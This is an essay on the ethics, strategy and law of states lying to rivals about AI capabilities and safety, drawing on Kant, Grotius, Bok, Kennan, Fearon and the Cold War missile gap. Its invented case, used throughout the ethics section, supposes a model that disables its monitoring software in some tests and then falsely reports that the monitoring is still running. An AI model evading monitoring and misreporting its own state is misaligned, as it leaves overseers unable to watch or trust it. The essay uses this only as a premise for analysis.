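# Lying to rival states about AI programmes: ethics, trust and coordination

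## What counts as lying to a rival state about AI

Lying to a rival state about artificial intelligence (AI) means telling its government something false about what AI systems can do or how dangerous they are. The two leading AI powers are the United States and China, whose officials met to discuss AI in 2026. Several American companies openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, which Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call powerful AI. Some writers expect that a state that alone had such systems could impose its will on all others indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that any technology could make this possible, but add that a government might still attack a rival to prevent it, even at some risk of nuclear war.

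Suppose two governments are racing to build such systems. Each can see some of the other's work, such as new data centres and published models, but not the other's unreleased models or their test results. Each must decide what to tell the other. It may make capability claims, about what its systems can do, how much computing power it has or how far ahead it is. It may also make safety claims, about how dangerous a system is or how well its developers control it.

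### Lies, misleading truths, bluffs and concealment

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the hearer will believe it. A minister lies by telling a foreign counterpart that a new model cannot break into power grids after reading test results showing that it can. A minister who repeats a company's inflated results in good faith is mistaken but has not lied.

A misleading truth is a true statement chosen so that the hearer will draw a false conclusion. "No model we have released can do that" is a misleading truth if an unreleased one can. The political scientist John Mearsheimer would call this a lie. In *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), he counts arranging true facts to imply a falsehood as lying, and uses "spinning" to mean playing up convenient facts and playing down awkward ones. The narrower definition, which excludes misleading truths, is useful in practice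 because the hearer of one can ask about the unreleased models. The speaker must then admit the fact, refuse to answer or lie.

A bluff is a lie about what the speaker will do or would settle for. A government bluffs if it threatens to cut off a rival's chip supply unless the rival halts a training run, but has already decided not to carry out the threat. Some people argue that bluffing is not lying, since everyone in a negotiation expects it. Mearsheimer disagrees because each side still means to deceive the other.

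Concealment is keeping a fact from a rival without asserting anything false, as when a government says nothing about a model it has finished. Most people judge it more leniently than lying.

Some cases fit these definitions badly. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, reviewing Mearsheimer in *The Bodyguard of Lies* (2016), recalls a British operation in the Second World War that left a corpse carrying a forged letter off the coast of Spain. The British planted a statement for others to find but did not assert it themselves. An AI equivalent would be a faked test report left for foreign spies to steal. Dworkin also asks about a speaker who gives an assurance with no idea whether it is true. This can easily happen with safety claims, because developers often do not know how their systems will behave. An official who calls a system safe without knowing whether it is has perhaps not lied about the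 system, but if the official claims to know, that is a lie about the state of the evidence.

### Four directions of deceit

A government may overstate its capability to deter an attack or to persuade a rival that competing is not worthwhile. Coffey's (2011) review of *Why Leaders Lie* repeats Mearsheimer's example of Hitler, who exaggerated German military power in the 1930s to deter and coerce other states. Exaggerating AI capability carries an added risk, because a rival that believes the claim may cut corners to catch up, or attack before the gap widens.

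That risk gives governments a motive to understate their capability. A government that looks weaker than it is avoids alarming its rivals and keeps the advantage of surprise. Coffey lists Israel's handling of its nuclear weapons in the 1960s as an example. James Fearon's 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes an older case of plain concealment. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japanese leaders knew far better than the Russians how well Japan's army could fight. Revealing this might have won concessions from the Tsar, but it would also have shown the Russians what to prepare for. Russia was confident that Japan would not dare attack and made no real compromise.

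Overstating safety helps a government escape pressure to pause a project or admit inspectors, and it can also keep a rival slow. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reserved the right to relax their safeguards if others relaxed theirs. A competitor that had secretly dropped its own precautions would gain by hiding this, since the others would still be held back by theirs.

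Overstating danger is a more direct way to influence a rival's decisions. A government that exaggerates the risk of losing control of AI, while continuing its own development, hopes the rival will slow down alone. The statement "Our new model is too dangerous to release" is both a warning about the model and a boast about its capabilities.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker the same whether it is true or false. Fearon used a simple model to show why it often fails between rivals. Two states must divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, suppose state A would win a prize of size 1 with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and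 *c*<sub>B</sub>. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer any share for A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to fighting. But if each side is certain it would win the $100, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy both.

Honest talk about their strength would bring the two estimates together. But however strong state B really is, it does best to make whichever announcement leads A to demand least. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon proves that A will make the same demand whatever B announces, provided that making the announcement does not in itself leave B worse off and A does not choose its demands at random.

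The same reasoning applies to a capability claim. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has an AI system able to disable air defences. If the rival would claim to have one whether or not it did, the claim should leave the estimate at 30%. But suppose the rival stages a demonstration, which it would do 80% of the time if it had the system and could fake only 10% of the time if it did not. Seeing the demonstration should raise the estimate to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%.

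Rivals discount true warnings as well as false ones. In Fearon's account, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July 1914 that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect on the Germans, whose foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

Cheap talk can sometimes be informative. Fearon allows that it may be credible between states that deal with each other often enough to want a reputation for honesty. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, the political scientist Robert Trager cites an earlier mathematical result that cheap talk can carry information when several issues are at stake, even where it would carry none about a single issue. For example, a government that has to say which of two concessions it wants more reveals something about its priorities.

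A costly signal is an act whose burden an honest state can bear but a dishonest one would find too great. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) distinguishes such signals by when the sender bears that burden. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has matched each type to measures on AI.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
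| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Bit by bit, in the future | Continuing checks on AI systems and on the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover the money through later conduct | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a promise more credible when they were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low.

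These signals work less well for promises about powerful AI. Patell and Guest consider an American promise not to use such systems to destroy rival states. An aggressive government could make almost any sacrifice to appear restrained, wait until it had overwhelming power and then break its word. Even a sincere government might change its mind or lose office. Patell and Guest think reassurance is easier if the rival is unsure that the United States will ever gain such power, because a modest increase in confidence may then be enough to prevent an attack.

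The four directions of deceit also differ in how well an honest state can answer suspicion. A state can prove that it has a capability by using it, but no single act can prove that it lacks one. A state that sincerely fears its own technology can support its claim by slowing its own programme, since a state that only wants others to slow down would lose ground by doing the same.

### Why outsiders struggle to judge AI

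During the Cold War, each side could at least count the other's missiles. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in her chapter of a collection written with colleagues, that AI offers no such visible indicators. Progress lies in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot enter, and developers can copy, hide or selectively disclose software. Some traces remain, such as electricity use, the number of chips and published test scores, but they reveal less about what a country's best unreleased model can do than about roughly how much effort the country is making.

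Kreps concludes that the most dangerous period is when rivals must guess at each other's progress, and that fast, fairly open development would be safer. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed leads developers to cut corners. On either view, a successful lie can do damage because leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI.

The government itself may not know the facts. The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) found that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, and that their voluntary arrangements for informing the US government were already running into difficulty. An official can therefore tell a rival state something false without lying, and a company can deceive both its own government and the rival's.

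A company's statement should count as its government's if officials ordered or scripted it, or later adopted it as their own. International lawyers attribute private conduct to states on similar grounds. A government contract or shared nationality is not enough on its own. Officials who merely know that a company's boast is false and stay silent are concealing something, but they have not made the claim themselves.

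Rivals may not distinguish a company's claims from those of its home state. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who, in discussing DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A chief executive who exaggerates to impress investors may thus frighten a foreign military's leaders, even if no government has made any claim. CSET also warns that companies' interests can diverge from those of their home state, so that government and company signals contradict each other.

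### How often leaders lie to other states

When Mearsheimer began his study, he expected to find many cases of statesmen lying to one another, but he had to work hard to find any, and his chapter on the subject contains almost all those he could identify. Bluffs in bargaining were surprisingly rare. Leaders seemed more willing to lie to their own people than to each other.

John Mearsheimer's main explanation for why leaders seldom lie to rival states is that such lies rarely work. Rival governments already distrust each other, and according to The Christian Science Monitor's review of his book *Why Leaders Lie*, they judge each other by military capabilities, which are easier to check than words. Exposed lies can also damage relations. The United States Studies Centre's *What Lies Beneath*, another review, gives the example of President Eisenhower's lie about American spy flights over the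 Soviet Union, which worsened relations once Moscow produced the evidence. Leaders who lied constantly would also lose the ability to communicate with each other at all.

The evidence has serious limits. Mearsheimer says he did not test his claims systematically. According to The Christian Science Monitor, he also concedes that probably nobody can measure how often statesmen lie, given how much they say to each other. His count cannot include lies that nobody exposed. The result also depends on what counts as lying. According to the United States Studies Centre's reviewer, Mearsheimer admits that deception between governments would look fairly common if it included concealment and spin.

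It is hard to say whether the pattern will hold for AI. Mearsheimer expects more lying between adversaries, in crises and where competition over security is intense, and an AI race could involve all three. AI capabilities that are hard to check would also remove one of the obstacles to lying that he describes. But a government that cannot check a claim has good reason to ignore it, so a liar has little to gain. It is safer to predict that governments will often conceal information or tell only part of the truth, and will lie outright mainly in answer to direct questions.

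### When states reveal new weapons and when they hide them

A state can't deter a rival with a weapon the rival doesn't know about, but revealing the weapon may make it less effective. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) studied this choice in long peacetime rivalries. They found that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it with something similar and when the adversary would struggle to counter it. Their main case, American efforts to track Soviet submarines during the Cold War, supported this prediction.

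*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), an earlier article by the same authors, gives one example of concealing a capability and one of revealing it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command. The Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly cheaply, so Washington kept quiet. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration exposed Moscow's false account by revealing that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. That ability was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was unlikely to overhaul its procedures.

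A state can also show what a weapon does and lie about how it works. Green and Long describe an apparent American success with this approach in the 1980s, when the Soviets learned that stealth aircraft were real but received false technical details. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system able to counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends disclosing the ability and withholding the technical data, which requires no lie.

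A crisis can give a state reason to reveal a capability it would otherwise keep secret. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington used a formal model of an aggressor and a defender to identify three situations in which this is rational. A much stronger state that its rival has underestimated can reveal a capability instead of applying military pressure. When the two sides are equally strong, a defender can reveal one to make a risk-taking rival more cautious. A state whose forces have performed badly in another war can reveal one to repair its reputation, and Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to do this after its losses in Ukraine. In all three situations, the disclosure works only if the rival notices it and revises its estimate.

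Under Green and Long's distinction, a state has reason to conceal some AI capabilities and reveal others. An AI system that attacks through an unknown flaw in a rival's software resembles CANOPY WING because the rival can repair the flaw once it learns of it, so the owner will want to keep the system secret. A general lead in AI is harder to counter and therefore safer to reveal, although revealing it shows the rival what is possible and gives it a reason to copy.

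## Is lying to a rival wrong? One decision under ethics and law

Writers on ethics and law disagree about whether a state may lie to a rival, and an invented case makes their positions easier to compare. State A's AI programme is about six months ahead of state B's. In safety tests, A's most capable model, which it has not released, switched off its monitoring software in roughly one trial in fifty and then reported that the software was still running. A's engineers do not know why, or whether the model would do this outside the tests. The two states are at peace but distrust each other, and B is building a similar model. At a meeting of diplomats, B's envoy asks whether A's best model has ever acted against its developers' instructions.

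A can give four kinds of answer:

- The truth: "Yes, in some tests, and we do not yet know why."
- A refusal: "We do not discuss unreleased models."
- False reassurance: "No, our tests have found nothing of the kind."
- Exaggeration: "Yes, and we have twice lost control of it. You should stop training yours." In fact A has never lost control of the model.

False reassurance might spare A from demands to pause its programme. Exaggeration might slow B down. If A tells the truth, B might test its own model more carefully, or it might race harder because A's lead is worth less than it seemed.

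A could also offer a misleading truth, such as "Our safety evaluation is not finished yet."

### Does a rival have a right to the truth?

Immanuel Kant gave the strictest answer in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). The French writer Benjamin Constant had argued that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that a murderer asking where his victim is hiding has no such right. Kant replied that truth is not a possession that some people have a right to and others don't. He held that anyone who has to make a statement owes truthfulness to everybody, whatever harm follows. A lie to the murderer may not wrong the murderer, but it wrongs humanity in general, because it makes all statements less believable and so weakens every right based on a contract.

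Kant's duty of truthfulness covers statements that the speaker cannot avoid making, such as a forced yes or no. His essay rules out false reassurance and exaggeration, but it leaves A free to decline to answer, because B's envoy cannot force a reply.

Declining to answer keeps the secret only if A also declines when it has good news. Suppose B knows that A never lies, and thinks there is a 30% chance that A's tests went badly. If A always announces good results, B can infer from a refusal that the results are bad. If A announces only half of its good results, a refusal should raise B's estimate to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.35), or about 46%. If A never discusses unreleased models, B's estimate stays at 30%. A state that wants to keep secrets without lying should therefore adopt a general rule of silence before it has anything to hide.

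Critics of Kant say that a rule against lying cannot be right if following it means betraying a hidden friend to a murderer. Kant answered that nobody can foresee the results of a lie. If the friend has slipped out of the house unnoticed, saying that he is not at home may send the murderer out to find him in the street, and Kant would hold the liar responsible for the death. This defence is weak because telling the truth can have unforeseen results too, and Kant excuses the honest speaker from blame for them only because he already assumes that honesty is a duty.

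Allen Wood's essay *Kant and the right to lie* (2011) notes that most Kantians who have discussed the subject have tried to distance themselves from Kant's more extreme claims, usually by arguing that these claims do not follow from his principles. Some interpreters think Kant's own theory of rights permits a lie to someone who is using force against another person. On that reading, A could lie to a government that threatened to attack unless A answered, but not to an envoy who merely asked a question.

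The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius (1625) argued in *What is Lawful in War*, a chapter of his treatise on war and peace, that a lie in the strict sense violates a right of the person addressed. He reasoned that people who use language tacitly agree to respect each other's freedom of judgement, and that a false statement breaks this agreement. But the right can lapse, or the hearer can give it up.

Grotius noted that Plato, Xenophon and other respected writers allowed false statements to an enemy in war. He limited this permission to statements that could harm only public enemies, and he excluded promises, because a promise gives even an enemy a right to have it kept. He had fewer objections to concealment, since nobody has to disclose everything they know or intend. He also accepted ambiguous answers to an "urgent and impertinent question".

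Under these rules, A may decline to answer but may not falsely reassure B. The two states are at peace, so B is not a public enemy, and other people would rely on A's statement. Grotius would also have doubts about the misleading truth. He called ambiguous language wicked in matters that demand openness, giving contracts and the welfare of mankind as examples.

A defender of lying could reply that the tacit agreement has lapsed between bitter rivals, since neither expects the other to be candid. But lying to B is pointless unless B still partly believes A, so some of the trust that Grotius wanted to protect must remain. His theory also lets each state decide for itself whether its rival has lost the right to the truth, a practical weakness that Kant's theory avoids.

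One possible remedy comes from Grotius himself, who wrote that the parties to a treaty can agree that one of them will keep certain points to itself. A and B could agree in advance that neither has to describe the abilities of its unreleased models, but both must answer questions about loss of control.

One of Grotius's exceptions could more plausibly cover exaggeration. He allowed deception when it is the only way to save an innocent life or to divert someone from a terrible act, and A might sincerely believe that B's programme will end in disaster. But A has an alternative to lying here. It could share its real test results, which are alarming, and B could repeat the tests on its own model.

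### Lies that spoil a later agreement

The sixth preliminary article in Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) forbids a state at war to commit acts that would make mutual confidence impossible afterwards. His examples are using assassins and poisoners, breaking the terms of a surrender and inciting treason in the enemy state. He argued that without some confidence in each other's character, enemies could not make peace, and the fighting would turn into a war of extermination. He held that this article applies immediately and in all circumstances.

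Kant's reasoning helps distinguish more harmful lies from less harmful ones, although his list does not include lying and the article concerns war. An agreement on AI safety would depend partly on each state's reports about its own tests and accidents, because outsiders can see little of either. If B discovered that A had lied about its tests, B would have little reason to accept such reports from A again. A lie about the size of a data centre would do less lasting damage, because B could check A's later statements against satellite images.

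Under the first article, a peace treaty is not valid if a party signs it with a secret reservation that could lead to another war. The AI equivalent would be a government that agreed to a pause while planning to resume training secretly.

Kant did not condemn all secrecy between states. He observed that a state may frighten others into attacking first by accumulating money, but that this danger is smaller because outsiders can't easily find out how rich the state is. By the same reasoning, A's silence about its lead might make an attack less likely.

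One objection is that states have reached lasting settlements after enormous deceptions. Britain and its allies repeatedly deceived Germany in the Second World War, and West Germany joined their military alliance in 1955. But that settlement followed Germany's defeat and occupation, and the Allies dealt with a new government. Two undefeated nuclear powers would have to deal with the governments that had deceived them. Before 2003, few governments believed Iraq's true denials that it had weapons of mass destruction, which suggests that a state cannot restore its credibility just by starting to tell the truth.

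The philosopher Sissela Bok took up Kant's essay in *A Strategy for Peace* (1989). According to *Pursuing Peace*, a review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor, she drew four standards for foreign policy from the essay: renouncing violence, being truthful and accurate, keeping commitments and strictly limiting secrecy. In an earlier essay, *Secrets and Deception* (1985), Bok described a cycle in which nations that distrust one another, often with good reason, arm themselves and turn to secrecy and deception. Their rivals then become more distrustful, arm further and consider new deceptions of their own.

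Bok's *Lying* (1978) offers a procedure for deciding whether a particular lie is justified. Someone tempted to lie should first look for an honest alternative, then weigh the moral reasons on each side, and finally ask whether reasonable people, including those the lie would deceive, could accept it after discussion. Bok accepted that a state entitled to resist a threat by force may also resist it by deceit. But she warned that governments often misjudge who their enemies are, and that lies intended for enemies also deceive allies and citizens.

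False reassurance and exaggeration both fail the first step of Bok's procedure because A has alternatives to lying. It can decline to answer instead of giving false reassurance, and it can give a true warning instead of exaggerating.

Bok's critics can say that a state that commits to honesty will lose to one that does not. If A admits its test failures, B learns something valuable and may give nothing in return. Kirkus Reviews (1989) found *A Strategy for Peace* thoughtful but somewhat naive about the passions that ideology stirs up. But Bok did not ask states to be credulous. The same review quotes her remark that pure trust is "no more conducive to survival than is pure oxygen". The Los Angeles Times' review of the book quotes her saying that the reasons for mutual fear are "real enough and powerful enough" to keep nations from decisively reducing the nuclear threat.

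This reply works better for truthfulness than for openness. A can avoid false statements while checking everything B says, and can offer to exchange test results one for one. But if A limited its own secrecy as strictly as Bok wanted and B did not, B would gain an advantage.

### Can a leader's duty to citizens justify the lie?

Realists about international politics judge foreign policy mainly by how well it protects the state. George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, set out the moral basis for this view in *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985). He argued that a government is an agent, like a lawyer or a doctor, and that its main obligation is to the interests of the society it represents. He identified these interests as military security, the integrity of political life and the well-being of the people, and argued that a government needs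 no moral justification for pursuing them. He added that there is no internationally accepted moral code for it to appeal to.

John Mearsheimer applies a similar standard to lying. Dworkin quotes him saying that he looks at international lying "from a strictly utilitarian perspective", asking whether it serves a useful purpose. On this view, A's leaders should give whichever answer best protects their own people, which could be a lie.

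Kennan's comparison with lawyers raises a difficulty, because a lawyer must serve the client but may not lie to the court or the other side. Realists can answer that judges punish lawyers who deceive, so honest lawyers do not put their clients at a disadvantage. States have no such authority above them. That explains why A needs secrets and defences, but A would still have to show that this particular lie made its citizens safer.

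Kennan did not think governments should lie freely. He wrote that a state loses its immunity from moral reproach if it denies that its rivals' security needs are as legitimate as its own. After the Second World War he supported creating an American organisation for secret operations, but he later regretted it. He believed the success of American diplomacy depended on its "inherent honesty and openness of purpose". He thought foreign policy was too intricate to rule out secret operations entirely, but he wanted them to be rare.

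Some of Kennan's reasons were specific to the United States. He thought Americans could not keep secrets, largely because of their news media, and that duplicity conflicted with the country's traditions. A government with tighter control over its press and companies might expect a lie to stay hidden longer.

In *Political Action*, the political theorist Michael Walzer (1973) argued that good leaders must sometimes do wrong and are still guilty when they do. He called this the problem of "dirty hands". In his example, a politician who believes that torture is always wrong orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. Walzer thought the order might be the right decision and still be a moral crime. Similarly, a lie might be the best choice open to A's leaders and still be a wrong against B.

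Many philosophers consider this idea confused, since it seems to make the same act both right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes Kai Nielsen's objection that a leader who faces two evils should choose the lesser, and may feel guilty afterwards without being guilty. Walzer had already considered a related utilitarian suggestion, that moral rules are only guidelines and that guilt is useful because it stops people from breaking them too readily. He replied that people who break a moral rule for a good cause usually offer excuses as well as justifications, and that by offering an excuse they admit fault. He also doubted that anyone who thought guilt was merely useful would keep feeling it.

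Even someone who finds Walzer's theory paradoxical might accept its practical advice. Walzer wanted a definite penalty for a definite offence, because leaders who only suffer in private set their own penalty. To apply this, A's leaders could record who authorised the lie and why, and give the record to an independent inquiry once the danger had passed. A leader who expected such an inquiry would be less likely to lie for convenience.

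Walzer's answer also depends on how serious the threat must be. One of his examples in 1973 was a candidate who makes a corrupt deal with a local party boss to win an important election. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later restricted dirty hands to cases where a community's survival is at stake. The philosopher Bernard Williams treated lying as less serious, counting it among the disagreeable things that politicians often have to do, along with breaking promises and making misleading statements.

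Under Walzer's earlier view, a large diplomatic advantage might justify false reassurance. Under his later view, the lie would have to prevent a disaster, such as an attack that B would launch if it learned that A's best system was unreliable. A refusal to answer would also have to be nearly as dangerous as the truth, because otherwise A would have no need to lie.

### What a shared danger changes

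A rival's false belief about AI safety may also harm the state that deceived it, though most traditional arguments about deceiving an enemy assume that only the enemy suffers. If B trains a similar model and does not think to check whether the model disables its own monitoring, an accident in B could damage power grids or hospitals in A.

Kennan reasoned this way about the Cold War. He thought war between great industrial powers and the ruin of the natural environment were the world's two supreme dangers. He wrote that the worst the Soviet Union could do to the United States, short of nuclear war, would be a much smaller tragedy than failing to prevent these. National interest alone was therefore enough reason to put preventing them first. If the risk from AI is comparable, A's duty to its own citizens could require it to warn B.

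But some leaders would regard B's victory in the race as a catastrophe too. Suppose a warning lowers the chance of an accident in B by *x* and raises B's chance of winning by *y*. If *L* is the harm the accident would do to A, and *D* is the harm of losing the race, the warning is worth giving when *xL* is greater than *yD*. For example, a warning that cuts the risk of an accident by two percentage points and raises B's chance of winning by one is worth giving if the two outcomes are equally bad, but not if losing would be four times as bad as the accident.

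A can reduce *y* by choosing its words carefully. The warning "Check whether your model switches off its monitoring" would help B prevent an accident but reveal little about how to build a better system. A shared danger gives A a strong reason to pass on at least this much, and an even stronger reason not to offer false reassurance, which could make B less careful about the fault A has found.

Third countries have a separate claim to honesty. Their companies and hospitals may use A's models, and an accident could harm them even though they have taken no part in the race. If A falsely reassures B in public, it deceives these countries too. If A lies to B in private, it might still have to deceive its allies, because an honest warning to them could leak.

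A's own citizens also bear the risk. Kennan's view of government as an agent counts against a public lie, since an agent should not deceive the people it represents about a danger to them. Citizens can reasonably authorise their government to keep some secrets, and a legislative committee can examine them in private. It is harder to see how citizens could authorise false assurances about a product they will use.

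Grotius was more tolerant of deceiving one's own side. He excused a general who encourages his troops with false news, on the grounds that they will be grateful afterwards and will soon learn the truth. Neither reason fits A's case well, because people who had relied on the faulty model would probably not be grateful, and A might have to hide the fault for years.

### When the risk of exposure outweighs the gain

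Even a leader who cares only about results has to consider whether B will find out. Let *g* be what A gains from a lie if B doesn't discover it, and *c* what A loses if B does, both compared with telling the truth. If the chance of discovery is *p*, A's average gain from lying is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pc*, which is positive only when *p* is below *g* ÷ (*g* + *c*). If *g* is 1 and *c* is 4, the chance of discovery must be below 20%.

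The chance of discovery accumulates. At 5% a year, the total chance is 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 18.5%, after four years and 22.6% after five. The lie therefore fails the test within five years, even though discovery is unlikely in any single year. The table shows when the total passes the limit under other assumptions, with *g* equal to 1.

| Cost if discovered | Highest acceptable chance of discovery | At 2% a year | At 5% a year | At 10% a year |
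|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Year 35 | Year 14 | Year 7 |
| 4 | 20% | Year 12 | Year 5 | Year 3 |
| 9 | 10% | Year 6 | Year 3 | Year 2 |

This calculation assumes that A loses the whole benefit of the lie when B discovers it. But A might need to mislead B only for the six months it takes to repair the model, and might keep the benefit even if B later discovers the lie. The lie is then worth *g* − *pc*, and the limit rises to *g* ÷ *c*, or 25% in the main example. At 5% a year, the total chance of discovery passes 25% in the sixth year. A late discovery still matters, because A may by then want B to trust it in negotiations.

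Lying is often more usefully compared with silence than with telling the truth. Suppose that, relative to telling the truth, a successful lie is worth 1, a discovered lie is worth −4 and a refusal to answer is worth 0.8. If *p* is the probability of discovery, the lie's average value is 1 − 5*p*, which is greater than 0.8 only when *p* is below 4%. A yearly risk of 5% is above that threshold in the first year. When a refusal protects most of what A wants to protect, a lie is worthwhile only if it is almost undetectable.

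A's leaders would need three facts to apply the test. One is the chance of discovery, which depends on how many people know the truth. If 200 employees know about the test results and each independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing them in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 18%. Spies could also steal the results, or the model could misbehave in public after its release.

A would also need to know how much harm the loss of trust would do. The harm may be small if B already disbelieves most of what A says, but then B is unlikely to believe the lie either. The harm is greatest when A hopes to negotiate a safety agreement or expects to have to give B an urgent warning one day.

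The effect on B's caution is the hardest to estimate, and it matters even if B never discovers the lie. Suppose false reassurance leads B to skip some tests, which raises the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. If the harm to A from such an accident would be 100, the added expected harm is 1, enough to cancel the gain. The lie can also make B more cautious, since formal models of AI races show that more information about a rival does not always make developers more careful.

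A's true results are already alarming, so the only gain from exaggerating them is the extra caution that the false details produce. If B's own tests then revealed a much smaller problem than A had claimed, B might discount A's next warning.

The test does not specify whose gains and losses should count. A realist would count only those of A's citizens. A utilitarian in the usual philosophical sense would count everyone's, and so would reject a lie that helped A slightly but harmed B greatly. The two would agree more often when an accident could harm both countries.

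### What international law forbids

International law has no general rule that states must tell each other the truth. It restricts deception in particular settings, but most of these restrictions do not apply to the case of A and B.

The laws of war permit many lies. Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions allows ruses that mislead an enemy, including camouflage, decoys and misinformation, such as false broadcasts about troop numbers. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means persuading enemies that the laws of war entitle them to protection, or oblige them to grant it, while intending to betray that trust. A soldier who pretends to surrender in order to shoot commits perfidy.

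These rules apply to armed conflict, so in a peacetime AI race the article neither prohibits A's lie nor permits it. If the two states went to war, a false claim about a model's safety would normally be a ruse, because it would not invite B to rely on any legal protection. Using a flag of truce to lure B's AI negotiators into captivity would be perfidy.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) applies in peacetime but mainly concerns agreements. Article 26 requires states to perform treaties in good faith. Article 49 lets a state treat its consent to a treaty as invalid if another negotiating state obtained that consent by fraud. No treaty exists when B's envoy asks the question, so neither article forbids a false answer.

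The position would change if A's exaggerated warning persuaded B to sign a treaty to pause training. If B later discovered the lie, it could rely on article 49 to escape the treaty, and A would lose the pause it had lied to obtain, perhaps when it was most needed. The convention's drafters noted that there were few precedents for treaty fraud, so B could not be sure how a court would treat a less obvious deception, such as a misleading silence.

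A state can also bind itself without a treaty. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to rule against French atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. French leaders, including the president, had publicly said that France would stop such tests after that year's series. The court held that these statements legally bound France because it had made them publicly and with the intention of being bound. They were binding even though no other state had given anything in return or formally accepted them.

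This rule does apply to a peacetime AI race, but it covers only commitments about future conduct. If A's president publicly promised not to release the model until it passed certain tests, and clearly intended the promise to be binding, A could have a legal duty to keep it. "Our tests have found nothing" is a claim about past results, so the rule does not cover it. A separate doctrine, estoppel, can prevent a state from going back on a clear statement that another state has relied on to its detriment. Estoppel might help B in a later dispute, but it does not make the original lie unlawful.

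The court's first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), comes closer to a duty to warn. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 people. The court found that Albania must have known about the minefield, and held it responsible for failing to warn approaching ships. It relied partly on basic considerations of humanity, which it said are even more demanding in peace than in war.

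A lawyer for B, or for a third country, could argue that a known and serious fault in an AI system is a similar hazard. The comparison is strongest if A has released the model abroad and knows that it may soon cause physical harm. It is much weaker if A keeps the model in its own laboratories, because Albania's duty concerned a specific danger to ships already sailing towards it.

Enforcement would be difficult even if the argument succeeded. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it in advance for disputes in general.

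## Overstated weapons: Soviet missiles and American interceptor tests

During the Cold War, each superpower tried to make an unfinished weapon look better than it was. Between 1957 and 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed to be building a large force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads to the United States, when the Soviet Union had only a handful. In 1983 the US Army planned to fake the success of a weapon designed to shoot down such missiles. Researchers can now use records from both countries to compare what the governments claimed, what they had and how their rivals reacted.

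### Khrushchev's missiles

The Soviet Union had a real lead when Khrushchev began boasting about its missiles. It first tested an ICBM successfully in August 1957, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket. The first successful full-range American ICBM test came more than a year later. According to History.com's *Nikita Khrushchev challenges United States to a missile shooting match*, Khrushchev warned in November 1957 that Soviet rockets could reach the American continent, which was true. A CIA study (1960) quotes a Soviet claim to have "outstripped" the United States in developing ICBMs, which was also defensible at the time.

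Khrushchev lied about the number of Soviet missiles. By early 1959 he was claiming that Soviet factories were mass-producing ICBMs, and he later boasted that they turned out rockets "like sausages". In 1961 the Soviet Union had only about four to six ICBMs ready to fire, while the United States had about 40. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, later gave the Soviet figure as four, and Khrushchev's son Sergei recalled six in an interview for the National Park Service.

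Khrushchev wanted political results from missiles he did not have. Horelick and Rush (1965), in *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, compared the military actions Soviet leaders threatened to take with those they could actually take. The main test was Berlin, where in November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms. He gained little from it. According to an internal CIA history (1975), the campaign faded in the first half of 1959 because the Western allies stayed united.

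### How the missile gap grew and disappeared

American fears of a "missile gap" began before most of Khrushchev's boasts. In November 1957, five weeks after Sputnik, a committee of experts led by Rowan Gaither reported to President Eisenhower. It warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and urged him to raise the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. The press soon learned of the secret report, and Democrats accused Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind.

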